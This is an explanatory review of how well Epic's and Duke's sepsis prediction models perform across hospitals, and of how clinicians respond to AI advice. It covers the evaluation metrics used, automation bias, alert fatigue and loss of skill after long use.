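Changing one number at a time shows which most affects the model's positive predictive value. If the model caught every case of sepsis at the same specificity, its positive predictive value would rise only to 20%. If it still missed 40% of cases but its specificity rose to 0.96, the value would be 39%. With the original sensitivity and specificity, the value would be 6% in a hospital where 1.8% of stays involved sepsis.

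Vendors sometimes quote the negative predictive value, the share of unflagged patients who do not have the condition. At Michigan this was 98%, but a system that never flagged anyone would have scored 96%.

### The first Epic Sepsis Model

Epic built the first version of its sepsis model with data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. The company reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. Hundreds of American hospitals were using the model by 2021, when researchers at the University of Michigan published an independent test, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*.

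The researchers examined the model's scores from 38,455 hospital stays in 2018 and 2019, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. The AUROC was 0.63. With an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. About 12% of the flagged stays involved sepsis. The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, or one for every 38 flagged stays.

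In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, researcher Karandeep Singh explains the gap between the two results. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals and departments use differently. It had also set the start of sepsis at the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had recognised, at the time they recognised it. The Michigan team used criteria closer to those of federal health agencies and removed scores that came after a clinician had intervened. Singh objected to Epic's definition of sepsis, which he considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful, but he did not accuse the company of a faulty calculation.

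### The current version at four health systems

Wong and colleagues tested the second version of Epic's sepsis model on 227,091 hospital encounters, including emergency visits, at four health systems between 2023 and 2025. Each site had tuned the model to its own past patients. For each site, the researchers chose the threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon Health & Science University | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
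|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of sepsis cases excluded in the first hour | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |
| Sepsis among remaining encounters | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 38.9% | 44.2% | 71.5% | 60.3% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
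| Median warning before the patient met Sepsis-3 | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |
| Median warning before clinicians first acted, or before Sepsis-3 if they had not | 7.1 hours | 3.4 hours | 1.4 hours | 3.2 hours |

The new version did better at every site than the first version, which had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84 and a positive predictive value of 7% to 14% on the same patients.

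MetroHealth had the highest AUROC, but a larger share of flags were correct in Oregon, where sepsis was more than three times as common. The model ranked patients by risk more accurately at the two systems where most sepsis began in the emergency department. Wong and colleagues suggest the model is better at recognising infections that patients already have when they arrive than those that start in hospital, where patients often have several other problems.

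The warning times cover only the cases the model detected, not the 40% it missed. Wong and colleagues measured each one from the first score above the threshold, however early it came. In Oregon, a quarter of the warnings came more than 81 hours before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and another quarter came less than 1.3 hours before. A high score three days early may have had nothing to do with the later infection, but it still counts as a successful prediction. The typical warning time at Emory was just under two hours, which leaves much less time to act.

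#### Cases missing from the first hour

Epic advises hospitals to ignore the model's scores during a patient's first hour if no complete blood count is available, because the scores vary too much without it. Patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without a blood count therefore had no usable score, and Wong and colleagues left them out of their analysis. At Michigan, these patients made up 30.1% of all sepsis cases.

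The reported sensitivity of 60% applies only to patients for whom the model had a usable score. These were about 70 of every 100 patients with sepsis at Michigan, and the model caught 42 of them. Even a perfect model could have given staff less than an hour's warning about the other 30, so excluding them does not make the model much less useful as an early warning, but a hospital cannot rely on it to find patients who arrive already very ill. More patients would be excluded at a hospital that processes blood tests slowly.

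#### How many alerts staff would have to check

The positive predictive values in the table count each encounter once, but the model produces a new score every 15 minutes. Wong and colleagues therefore also calculated how many high scores staff would have to evaluate to find one patient who went on to develop sepsis. Depending on the site, the number was 24 to 69 for sepsis within the next four hours, 21 to 35 for sepsis within 12 hours, and four to eight for sepsis at any later point in the stay.

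The right figure depends on how the hospital will use the alert. Four to eight may be acceptable for a list of patients to discuss at a daily meeting. A message that interrupts a nurse and calls for immediate action has to prove justified within hours, and few of these alerts would.

Most high scores came soon after admission. Wong and colleagues simulated silencing further alerts for eight hours after each one, which substantially reduced the number of alerts. The remaining alerts were no more likely to be correct. Removing repeated alerts about the same patient may reduce alert fatigue, but it does not make the model better at identifying which patients are ill.

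All four systems were already using the model's alerts, so this was not a silent trial. An alert may prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, and those orders form half of the Sepsis-3 label. The alert could therefore help create the label it is scored against. This effect was probably small, because sepsis rates did not change after the hospitals switched to the new version, and they had already been using alerts from the old one. Running both versions silently would have resolved the uncertainty, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care.

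### How the definition of sepsis changes the result

Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, ran the second version silently at nine hospitals between March and August 2024. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) compared the model's scores with three definitions of sepsis in the same 198,494 hospital encounters. The hospital group had trained the model on one of these definitions, Sepsis-3. SEP-1, a federal standard for judging the quality of hospital care, uses the older SIRS criteria. The Adult Sepsis Event, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention designed to track sepsis across the population, requires sustained antibiotic treatment and organ dysfunction.

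The researchers reported AUROC and the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). Precision is another name for positive predictive value, and recall for sensitivity. The curve shows how precision changes with recall as the threshold moves, and the area under it is roughly the average positive predictive value across all levels of sensitivity. A model that guesses at random has an AUPRC equal to the prevalence.

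| Definition | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC | AUPRC | AUPRC divided by prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | 2.9% | 0.89 | 0.24 | 8 |
| SEP-1 | 1.2% | 0.94 | 0.16 | 13 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | 2.0% | 0.85 | 0.11 | 6 |

A vendor could truthfully report an AUROC of 0.85 or 0.94 for this model, depending on the definition of sepsis. SEP-1 gives the highest AUROC and the greatest improvement over guessing, while Sepsis-3 gives the highest AUPRC, partly because it labels more patients as septic. Dutta and colleagues conclude that performance was highest for Sepsis-3, which is true for the share of flags that were correct but not for how well the model ranked patients.

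Definitions also differ in when sepsis is considered to begin. The median warning time was 3.4 hours under Sepsis-3, 4.5 hours under SEP-1 and 1.4 hours under the Adult Sepsis Event definition, although the model produced the same scores at the same times.

The same problem affects comparisons between studies. Dutta and colleagues mention a study that tested Epic's first version, using diagnostic codes to identify sepsis, and found an AUROC of 0.83, far above Michigan's 0.63. Epic had also used codes, and this shared definition may explain the similarity between the 0.83 and Epic's own figures as much as any difference between hospitals does.

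### Scoring each patient or each prediction

Tuttle and colleagues tested the current Epic model near Boston and found an AUROC of 0.86 in a patient-level analysis, which counts each hospital stay once. They used the highest score from the eight hours before sepsis began for patients who developed it, and the highest score from the whole stay for everyone else.

Suppose a patient's score exceeds the threshold on each of the first three days in hospital, and again on the fifth day, six hours before sepsis begins. This method counts one correct flag and omits the alerts on the first three days, although each would have sent a nurse to a patient without sepsis.

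Short stays can also make the model look better, because a patient who leaves after a few hours has little time to trigger a false alert. Half of the patients without sepsis left within 4.7 hours, while those with sepsis typically stayed for almost a week.

Tuttle and colleagues then assessed the predictions themselves. Every hour, starting two hours after admission, they took the highest score from the previous two hours and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight. They then averaged the hourly results. The AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.62 and the positive predictive value from 14.5% to 4%, or 24 false alerts for each true one.

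When they also silenced alerts for eight hours after each one, the AUROC dropped to 0.53, barely better than guessing, because false alerts early in a stay silenced later ones that would have been correct. This figure may be too pessimistic, since a nurse who responded to the early alert might still be watching the patient closely. But a hospital that plans to silence alerts should still test the model with that rule applied.

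Other studies have found a smaller drop. At the prediction level, Wong and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.86 for sepsis within four hours, and Dutta and colleagues reported 0.84 for sepsis within eight hours. The hospitals in those studies had tuned the model to their own patients, while Tuttle and colleagues used the general version. Tuttle and colleagues' averaging method may also have lowered their result, because high scores and sepsis were both most common soon after admission, and an hour-by-hour analysis doesn't count that pattern toward the model's accuracy.

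The right approach depends on the purpose. A patient-level result helps a hospital decide whom to put on a watch list, while a prediction-level result is closer to what a clinician experiences when an alert appears.

### Inputs that reveal what clinicians suspect

Because a doctor's orders can raise a sepsis score, a model may seem to predict a disease that someone already suspects. Researchers can test for this by discarding every score that came after the first sign of suspicion. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing* reports that a team there did this for the first version of Epic's sepsis model, using the records of 77,000 patients. When the team included scores from the whole hospital stay, the model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it 87% of the time. This fell to 62% when they used only scores from before the patient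 met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% when they used only scores from before anyone had ordered a blood culture.

All three figures are for the same model in the same hospital. The first could be used in marketing, but only the last shows whether the model would give a doctor new information.

Epic's second version loses less accuracy than the first when tests exclude scores from after clinicians begin ordering sepsis tests or treatment. When Wong and colleagues moved the cut-off back to the earliest order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, the AUROC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03 at each site. Dutta and colleagues found no drop under Sepsis-3 when they used only scores from before the first blood culture or antibiotic order.

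For lactate, however, using only the scores from before the first order lowered the AUROC under Sepsis-3 from 0.89 to 0.75 and raised the AUPRC from 0.24 to 0.38. Dutta and colleagues nevertheless write that performance did not degrade significantly before clinicians recognised sepsis. That conclusion fits the results for cultures and antibiotics but is hard to reconcile with the lower AUROC for lactate. The two measures could move in opposite directions if sepsis was more common among the remaining patients, which would raise the AUPRC even if the model ranked those patients less well.

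This kind of test is limited because it treats the first order in the record as the start of a doctor's suspicion. The doctor may have been worried for an hour before that. A nurse may have been worried for even longer and checked the patient's temperature more often, which gives the model extra readings.

### High AUROC with few correct alerts

Duke has routinely used its Sepsis Watch model since 2018. Valan, Prakash and colleagues tested it on 205,005 visits to four emergency departments run by Summa Health in Ohio (*Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, 2025). Its AUROC was between 0.906 and 0.960, which is unusually good for a model in a new health system. Its AUPRC was between 0.177 and 0.252.

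An earlier version of the paper, *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*, gives the figures for each department.

| Emergency department | AUROC | AUPRC | Positive predictive value at 60% sensitivity | Sensitivity when 20% of alerts are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akron City | 0.919 | 0.252 | 23.9% | 76.2% |
| Barberton | 0.906 | 0.248 | 23.1% | 70.9% |
| Green | 0.960 | 0.177 | 16.3% | 27.0% |
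| Wadsworth | 0.928 | 0.216 | 20.1% | 61.2% |

Green had the highest AUROC and the worst results on every other measure. Green and Wadsworth are emergency departments with no hospital attached. A likely explanation is that Green sees many patients with minor problems and few with sepsis. A model can easily rank someone with pneumonia above someone with a sprained ankle, and each such pair raises the AUROC. Separating sepsis from other serious illness is harder.

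The results from Mass General Brigham fit this explanation. The Epic model's AUROC under Sepsis-3 was 0.89 overall, but 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department. About two-thirds of encounters were emergency visits after which the patient went home. A hospital that wants to use a model only on its wards should ignore a figure that includes those visits.

Valan and colleagues also show that raising the alert threshold makes a larger share of alerts correct but gives staff less warning. At Akron City, a very low threshold would catch almost every case an average of 7.1 hours early, but only 2.1% of alerts would be correct, so staff would check about 47 patients to find one with sepsis. Raising the threshold until 20% of alerts were correct would reduce the average warning to about four hours. The researchers recommend choosing the threshold after a silent trial in which front-line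 staff judge whether the flagged patients deserved a review.

The study is limited because it used stored records and left out patients who met the criteria within an hour of arrival. Its definition of sepsis also required a blood culture order, which excluded any case that no doctor suspected.

Wong and colleagues note that some models have higher published accuracy than Epic's, including Sepsis Watch and the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System, the forerunner of an FDA-cleared device from Bayesian Health. Differences in how studies define sepsis, which patients they include and how they score predictions can shift an AUROC by 0.1 or more, so a ranking based on separate studies is unreliable. A fair comparison would run the models on the same patients.

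### A review of Epic's tools, and Epic's reply

*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined 22 independent studies of Epic's predictive models, covering more than 2.3 million patients. The sepsis model's pooled AUROC was 0.65 (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 0.70), and the entire interval is below the range of 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic reported.

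Two other Epic tools also fell short of the company's figures. A model that estimates the risk of death within a year or so had a pooled AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.89 in Epic's own tests, and one that predicts unplanned readmission scored 0.70, compared with 0.73. The Deterioration Index, which warns that a patient is getting worse but does not name a condition, scored 0.79, close to Epic's figure of 0.80.

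Patel and colleagues count 11 sites for the sepsis estimate, but these come from only two organisations. Nine are hospitals in a single network, and the other two are separate studies at the University of Michigan. The AUROC at individual sites ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, and chance explains almost none of that variation. A hospital outside these two organisations could not have used the average of 0.65 to predict its own result.

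Epic replied that the studies mostly examined its first-generation models, according to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*. The company cited the validation by Wong and colleagues as independent evidence for its current sepsis model. It also said that the review's main finding, that models benefit from local testing and tuning, matches the advice it gives customers.

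The reply is correct about sepsis. All the pooled sepsis studies examined the first version, so the figure of 0.65 should not be used to judge the second. But many healthcare organisations were still using the first version in August 2025, and the review is directly relevant to them. Epic's preferred study also found large differences between hospitals and a positive predictive value of no more than 26%, even after each site had tuned the model.

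Local tuning and testing are harder for small hospitals. Patel and colleagues report that Epic recommends at least 35,000 hospital or emergency encounters for tuning. The two smallest hospitals in the Mass General Brigham study had 11,215 encounters between them in five and a half months, so each would need about three years to reach 35,000. In the same five and a half months, they had 102 sepsis cases under Sepsis-3, or about 50 each. If a model detected 30 of 50 cases, its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from about 46% to 74%.

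## How clinicians respond: over-reliance and ignored alerts

A correct suggestion helps a patient only if a clinician acts on it, and wrong suggestions are usually harmless unless followed. Over-reliance means accepting a wrong suggestion, or assuming nothing is wrong because the system gave no alert, when independent judgement would have been better. The opposite error is dismissing a correct suggestion.

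All of these errors can happen on one ward in one morning. A loose oximeter probe raises one patient's score, an alert suggests sepsis, and a doctor gives antibiotics although the patient's breathlessness comes from heart failure. A second patient has early sepsis but scores just below the alert threshold, so the nurse does not bring the next observations forward. An alert correctly identifies sepsis in a third patient, but the doctor has already closed several false alerts that day and closes this one too. Telling staff to be more sceptical of alerts might protect the first patient, but it would put the third at greater risk.

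### Wrong suggestions, silence and dismissed warnings

The clearest measurements come from studies of doctors who read medical images, because researchers can give many doctors the same cases and know the right answers. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly.

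Experience gave more protection in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, where nine readers looked for aneurysms, or bulges in arteries, in brain scans. When software marked an aneurysm that did not exist, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable fell from 63.3% to 23.3%. Among very experienced readers, the share stayed at 63.3%. Each of these percentages comes from only 30 readings.

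Sánchez also describes an eye-tracking study of errors caused by the absence of an AI prompt. Ten breast-screening readers in the NHS examined 60 sets of images with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71% when they worked alone and 39% when they used the AI. The researchers deliberately included many AI errors, so the study cannot show how often readers make such errors in practice. But it compares readers with their own unaided performance, so the drop was caused by using the system.

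Readers also reject correct suggestions. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, an AI system acted as the first reader and a human as the second. The human readers missed cancer in 45 of 1,760 observations. In 13 of these, the AI had marked the cancer and the human dismissed the mark, and in the other 32, neither found it.

Researchers name these errors inconsistently. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* uses "reliance" only for accepting the absence of an alarm as true, and treats "compliance" as a separate behaviour. Many medical papers use "error of omission" for missing something the system did not flag, but *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* uses it for failing to act on an accurate signal, which is nearly the opposite. Anyone comparing error rates between studies needs to check which behaviour the researchers counted.

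### Measuring reliance

The most informative method is to record a clinician's judgement, show the suggestion, and record the judgement again. Researchers can then count helpful switches (from wrong to right) separately from harmful ones (from right to wrong). In the invented example below, doctors decide whether each of 200 patients has sepsis, and the system's suggestion is correct for 160 of them.

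| Suggestion | First judgement | Final judgement | Patients | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Right | Right | 112 | No change |
| Correct | Wrong | Right | 30 | Helpful switch |
| Correct | Wrong | Wrong | 18 | Correct suggestion dismissed |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 14 | Wrong suggestion rejected |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 14 | Harmful switch |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 12 | Doctor and system made the same error |

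The doctors were right about 140 patients (70%) before the advice and 156 (78%) after it. Reporting only this improvement would hide the 14 harmful switches. When the suggestion was wrong, the doctors abandoned half of their correct judgements, and their accuracy fell from 70% to 35%.

Counting helpful and harmful switches separately also helps to predict the system's effect elsewhere. For example, the hospital might start using it on another ward, where only 60% of its suggestions are correct. If doctors there had the same initial accuracy and switched at the same rates, 200 patients would produce about 23 helpful switches and 28 harmful ones, and accuracy would fall from 70% to about 67%. For these doctors, the advice improves accuracy only if at least 65% of it is correct.

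Many studies measure reliance more crudely, by how often the clinician and the system agree. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, found 18 studies that recorded what clinicians did with AI advice. Eight of them used agreement, making it the most common measure. In the example above, doctors ended up agreeing with 26 of the 40 wrong suggestions, but in 12 of those cases they had made the same mistake before they saw the advice. Counting all 26 as over-reliance would nearly double the true figure of 14.

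For numerical judgements, researchers can calculate the weight a clinician gives to advice:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If a doctor puts the risk of sepsis at 20%, the system's estimate is 60% and the doctor moves to 30%, the weight is 10 ÷ 40, or 0.25. A weight of 0 means that the doctor ignored the advice, and 1 means that the doctor accepted it completely. The measure does not show whether the change improved the doctor's estimate.

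The drawback of recording a first judgement is that it commits the doctor to an opinion, which may make wrong advice easier to resist. On a ward, an alert can arrive before the doctor has thought about the patient at all. Studying how clinicians respond when the system gives no alert needs a different comparison, in which they assess the same cases with and without the system, as the breast-screening readers did.

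### A trial of deliberately wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested how doctors respond to wrong advice from a language model. The trial ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025 and included 44 doctors. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

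The researchers randomly assigned 22 doctors to each of two groups. Every doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as ordinary medical references. The researchers inserted errors into one group's recommendations for three of the six cases and left the control group's unaltered. The doctors didn't have to read the recommendations, but about 70% in both groups did, according to NEJM Clinician.

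Three doctors who did not know which group each participant was in scored the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and the proposed next steps. The control group averaged 84.9% and the group with errors 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Participants' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the control group and 76.1% in the group with errors.

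These averages cover all six cases, although only three contained errors. If the errors did not affect the other three cases, the loss on the affected ones was about 28 points. The comparison group received correct advice, so the 14 points combine the harm from wrong advice with the loss of any help correct advice would have given. The trial had no group without advice, which would have separated the two. As Sánchez points out, it also had no untrained doctors. The trial therefore shows that the course did not prevent the problem, but not whether the course reduced it.

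#### Automation bias or ordinary misinformation

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that wrong information from any source would ordinarily have this effect. They argue that a doctor who read a plausible mistake in a textbook, or heard it from a colleague, would also make a worse diagnosis, so the trial gives no reason to think that doctors are especially deferential to machines.

A trial could settle this by giving doctors identical wrong advice and telling some that it came from an AI system and others that it came from a specialist. Other groups would receive correct advice or none, and every doctor would record a judgement before seeing any advice. The objection would be right if the wrong advice worsened doctors' judgements equally in both groups, but if it worsened them more when doctors thought it came from AI, the difference would be due to automation.

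Gaube, Suresh and colleagues had already used part of this design in *Do as AI say* (2021). They showed eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine, with accurate advice for six and inaccurate advice for two. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers attributed it to an AI system in half of the experiment and to an experienced radiologist in the other half. Both the radiologists and the other doctors were much less accurate when the advice was wrong, and the supposed source made no significant difference to their accuracy.

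This result supports the objection, at least for short written advice about an X-ray. It may not apply to a chatbot that answers follow-up questions in confident prose. The experiment also had no group without advice, so it could not test whether wrong advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals in which wrong AI recommendations reduced accuracy to below the participants' unaided level.

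The choice of remedy for over-reliance depends on its cause. If people give too much weight to confident advice from any source, a course about the weaknesses of AI addresses only part of the problem. Hospitals would also need to make all advice easier to check.

Gaube and colleagues also found large differences between individual doctors. About 28% of radiologists and 42% of the other doctors gave the wrong diagnosis every time the advice was wrong, while 28% of radiologists and 17% of the other doctors rejected all the wrong advice. Each doctor saw only two inaccurate suggestions, so some of this variation is due to chance.

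Doctors' stated trust in AI is a poor guide to their behaviour. Radiologists in the experiment rated advice as worse when they thought it came from AI, but they followed it just as often. Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues (2025) describe a crossover study in which automation bias contributed to nearly half of the errors clinicians made with AI assistance. In interviews, all of the clinicians denied that the AI had misled them.

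### Whether doctors change their minds

Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, recorded doctors' decisions before and after advice from GPT-4. Fifty American doctors watched a video of an actor describing an odd, tired feeling and slight breathlessness after a walk, and saw a heart trace with subtle abnormalities. They answered four multiple-choice questions about risk, urgency and treatment, and could change each answer after seeing the advice. For the first two questions the advice was a prepared response, and for the last two the doctors could question the model themselves.

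The researchers randomly assigned each doctor to see either a white man or a Black woman playing the patient. Average scores rose from 47% to 65% among doctors who saw the white man and from 63% to 80% among those who saw the Black woman. The similar gains suggest that the advice did not add to racial or sex bias, but with only one case and 25 doctors in each group, the trial could have missed a moderate effect.

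Much of the improvement came from the first question. Only 12% of the doctors initially chose the correct answer, which was to give a full dose of aspirin and send the patient to the emergency department. Another 62% chose an urgent stress test within two or three days, and 26% chose to see the patient again in a week.

The trial shows that doctors will change a decision on a model's advice, but it is weaker evidence of how much the advice helped. Every doctor received advice, so there was no comparison group that reconsidered its answers without it. The model also worked from a text summary that described the abnormal heart trace, while the doctors had to spot the abnormality themselves. Goh and colleagues think this mattered little, because the patient's overall risk category would have been the same without that information.

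The trial did not set out to test wrong advice. This limitation matters because when the researchers repeated the same prompts in May 2024, ChatGPT sometimes recommended the stress test instead of the emergency department. Doctors' willingness to change their answers raised scores in the trial, but it would have lowered them if doctors who had first chosen correctly had switched to follow this wrong advice.

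In an earlier trial with the same lead author, doctors gained little from access to GPT-4. Sánchez reports that 50 doctors working through complex written cases scored a median of 76% with it and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 92%. Some doctors may have dismissed correct suggestions, and others may have asked questions that did not draw out the right answer, but the trial measured neither. In the chest-pain trial, by contrast, doctors received a finished answer to the first question, where they had the most room to improve.

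### What makes advice help or hurt

Jackson and colleagues reviewed 45 studies, each with at least 30 clinicians, to find out why AI advice improves decisions in some settings but not others. Their most consistent finding, in nine of ten studies, was that wrong advice lowered clinicians' performance. However, clinicians agreed with wrong advice less often than with correct advice, and wrong advice usually left them less confident.

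Clinicians who began with a negative view of AI were less likely to accept its recommendations, but no study tested whether this made their decisions better or worse. Clinicians with little confidence in their own first judgement were more likely to switch to the system's recommendation.

The effect of expertise was less clear. Nine studies found that AI improved the performance of experts and non-experts by similar amounts, six found a larger benefit for non-experts and two found a larger benefit for experts. Jackson and colleagues attribute these mixed results partly to differences in how much each group could improve. Experts tend to trust AI less and accept its advice less often. This protects them when the advice is wrong, but experts who are less accurate than the system perform worse by ignoring it. Explanations of the system's reasoning also had mixed effects, and in three studies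 they made wrong advice more persuasive.

The researchers therefore recommend aiming for "appropriate trust" instead of more trust. A clinician with appropriate trust accepts advice when it is likely to be better than their own judgement and rejects it otherwise. This goal is sensible but hard to achieve on a ward, where staff may never learn whether a suggestion was correct. None of the 45 studies tested giving clinicians feedback on their performance, and only one followed clinicians over time.

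### From test cases to hospital wards

The evidence that clinicians follow wrong advice comes almost entirely from artificial tasks. Qazi and colleagues used written cases, Goh and colleagues used a video, and the studies of X-rays, mammograms and brain scans used selected images. Of the 45 studies in the JAMIA review, only two took place during real patient care. Twenty-nine used images or video, and 12 used a simulated AI system whose advice the researchers controlled.

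Over-reliance could be higher or lower in test cases than on a ward. Half of the cases in the Pakistani trial included wrong advice, which would be unusual for a product in use, and no patient could be harmed. A doctor on a ward can also examine the patient again or ask a nurse. But the doctors in the trial had more than 12 minutes for each case, and AHRQ, the American federal agency for healthcare quality, notes that automation bias is more likely under time pressure or a heavy workload.

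The few studies from real care suggest that clinicians are not easily swayed. Jackson and colleagues cite two deployments, one to prevent blood clots in hospitalised children and the other to help with emergency triage, in which clinicians rejected advice that conflicted with their first judgement. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a language model prepared information for specialists before they saw patients. A classifier could not reliably tell the notes of doctors who received this help from those of doctors who did not, which suggests that the doctors who received it had not copied the model's assessments. But the trial included no planted errors, so it cannot show how doctors would have responded to a wrong assessment.

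Hospitals also record ignored alerts more fully than over-reliance. Record systems log every alert that a clinician closes, so dismissals are easy to count. But when a doctor accepts a wrong suggestion, nobody logs it as wrong, and when the system gives no alert and the doctor misses the diagnosis, nothing is logged. Over-reliance may therefore be more common in hospitals than the published evidence suggests.

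### Alert fatigue

Alert fatigue is a loss of responsiveness among staff who receive many alerts that need no action. One cause is that designers of safety systems usually set thresholds very low to miss few critical events, so most of the alarms are false, as *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* explains. People then respond more slowly or stop responding.

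Sepsis alerts add to an already noisy environment. Estimates of intensive-care monitor alarms range from 100–400 per bed per day to about 950 or more per patient. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* (2026) reports that 72% to 99% of alarms in earlier studies needed no action. In another estimate, 70.8% of alarms were valid and only 15.3% were false. These figures may not conflict, because an alarm can be valid without being useful. For example, if a patient's oxygen saturation drops for five seconds and then recovers, the alarm is accurate but needs no action from the nurse.

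Sepsis alerts are fewer, but they often repeat. *Barriers and facilitators to effective electronic health record-based sepsis screening* describes a children's intensive-care unit in Michigan that had 895 alerts for 406 patients in three months, or about ten a day. A year later it had 925 alerts for 140 patients, so the average rose from about two per patient to nearly seven. About half the alerts in each period were repeats.

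Doctors complain about the content of sepsis alerts as well as their number. Hospital clinicians interviewed for *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* (2026) rarely found them accurate or informative. In *End user experience of a widely used artificial intelligence based sepsis system*, users of Epic's system said they dismissed alerts when these conflicted with their own assessment, when they interrupted urgent work, or when staff were already evaluating the patient for sepsis.

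#### What an override rate shows

An override is a clinician's decision to close an alert without following it. For medication alerts, override rates can exceed 90%, according to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, which warns that overriding can become a habit. Rates vary widely with the type of alert:

| Alert | Alerts studied | Overridden |
|---|---|---|
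| High blood pressure in patients with kidney disease | 1,243 | 59.6% |
| Genetic risk from anti-inflammatory painkillers, 2020–2024 | 2,361 | 37.4% |

A high override rate does not prove that care is unsafe. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* (2026) notes that a clinician may override an alert because it is a duplicate, a known exception or wrong. At the University of Michigan, only 13% of the patients that Epic's current sepsis model flagged had sepsis, so a doctor with perfect judgement would reject the suggestion for the other 87%. A hospital therefore needs to measure the share of correct alerts that its staff dismiss, which requires reviewing the patients afterwards.

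In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, the study of blood pressure alerts, doctors' most common reason for overriding an alert was that they would repeat the measurement. This counts as an override, although checking a surprising reading is good practice.

Clinicians may pay more attention to new information. In *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice*, they overrode 60% of the painkiller alerts for patients who had taken this type of drug before, but about 4% for those who had not. Override rates ranged from 4% in emergency care to 57% in rheumatology, where many patients already take these drugs. Both alerts in the table concern treatment, so their override rates may not apply to diagnosis suggestions.

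### How false alarms and over-trust can coexist

Staff who ignore a system's alerts may still trust it when it gives no alert. The Michigan figures show how experience could lead them to do both, because a nurse on the ward would find that nearly seven in eight alerts were wrong but that the system was right 98% of the time when it gave none.

Patients without an alert usually don't have sepsis, but this is mainly because sepsis is rare, and the model still misses 40% of cases. A nurse who has learned to dismiss alerts could also feel reassured when none appears, and so give less attention to a patient who looks slightly unwell.

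Experiments with other systems make this plausible, but nobody has shown how often it happens with sepsis alerts. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* reports that people are more likely to become complacent when a system is highly reliable. In one experiment it cites, people caught more of a system's failures when the system was less reliable, but still fewer than when they did the task by hand.

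Raising the alert threshold could therefore make staff less likely to ignore alerts but more likely to over-rely on the system. Fewer false alerts would give staff more reason to respond, but the system would miss more patients, and staff who trusted it more might be less likely to notice those patients themselves.

### Loss of skill after long use

Clinicians who work with a system for months may become worse at working without it. The direct evidence comes from studies of colonoscopy in ordinary patient care. A doctor examines the bowel with a camera, and software marks possible polyps on the screen.

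Sánchez describes the study by Budzyń and colleagues that prompted concern. It covered 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres and compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those done without AI in the three months after. The share in which doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study had no comparison group that never used AI, so changes over time in patients or workload could explain some of the drop.

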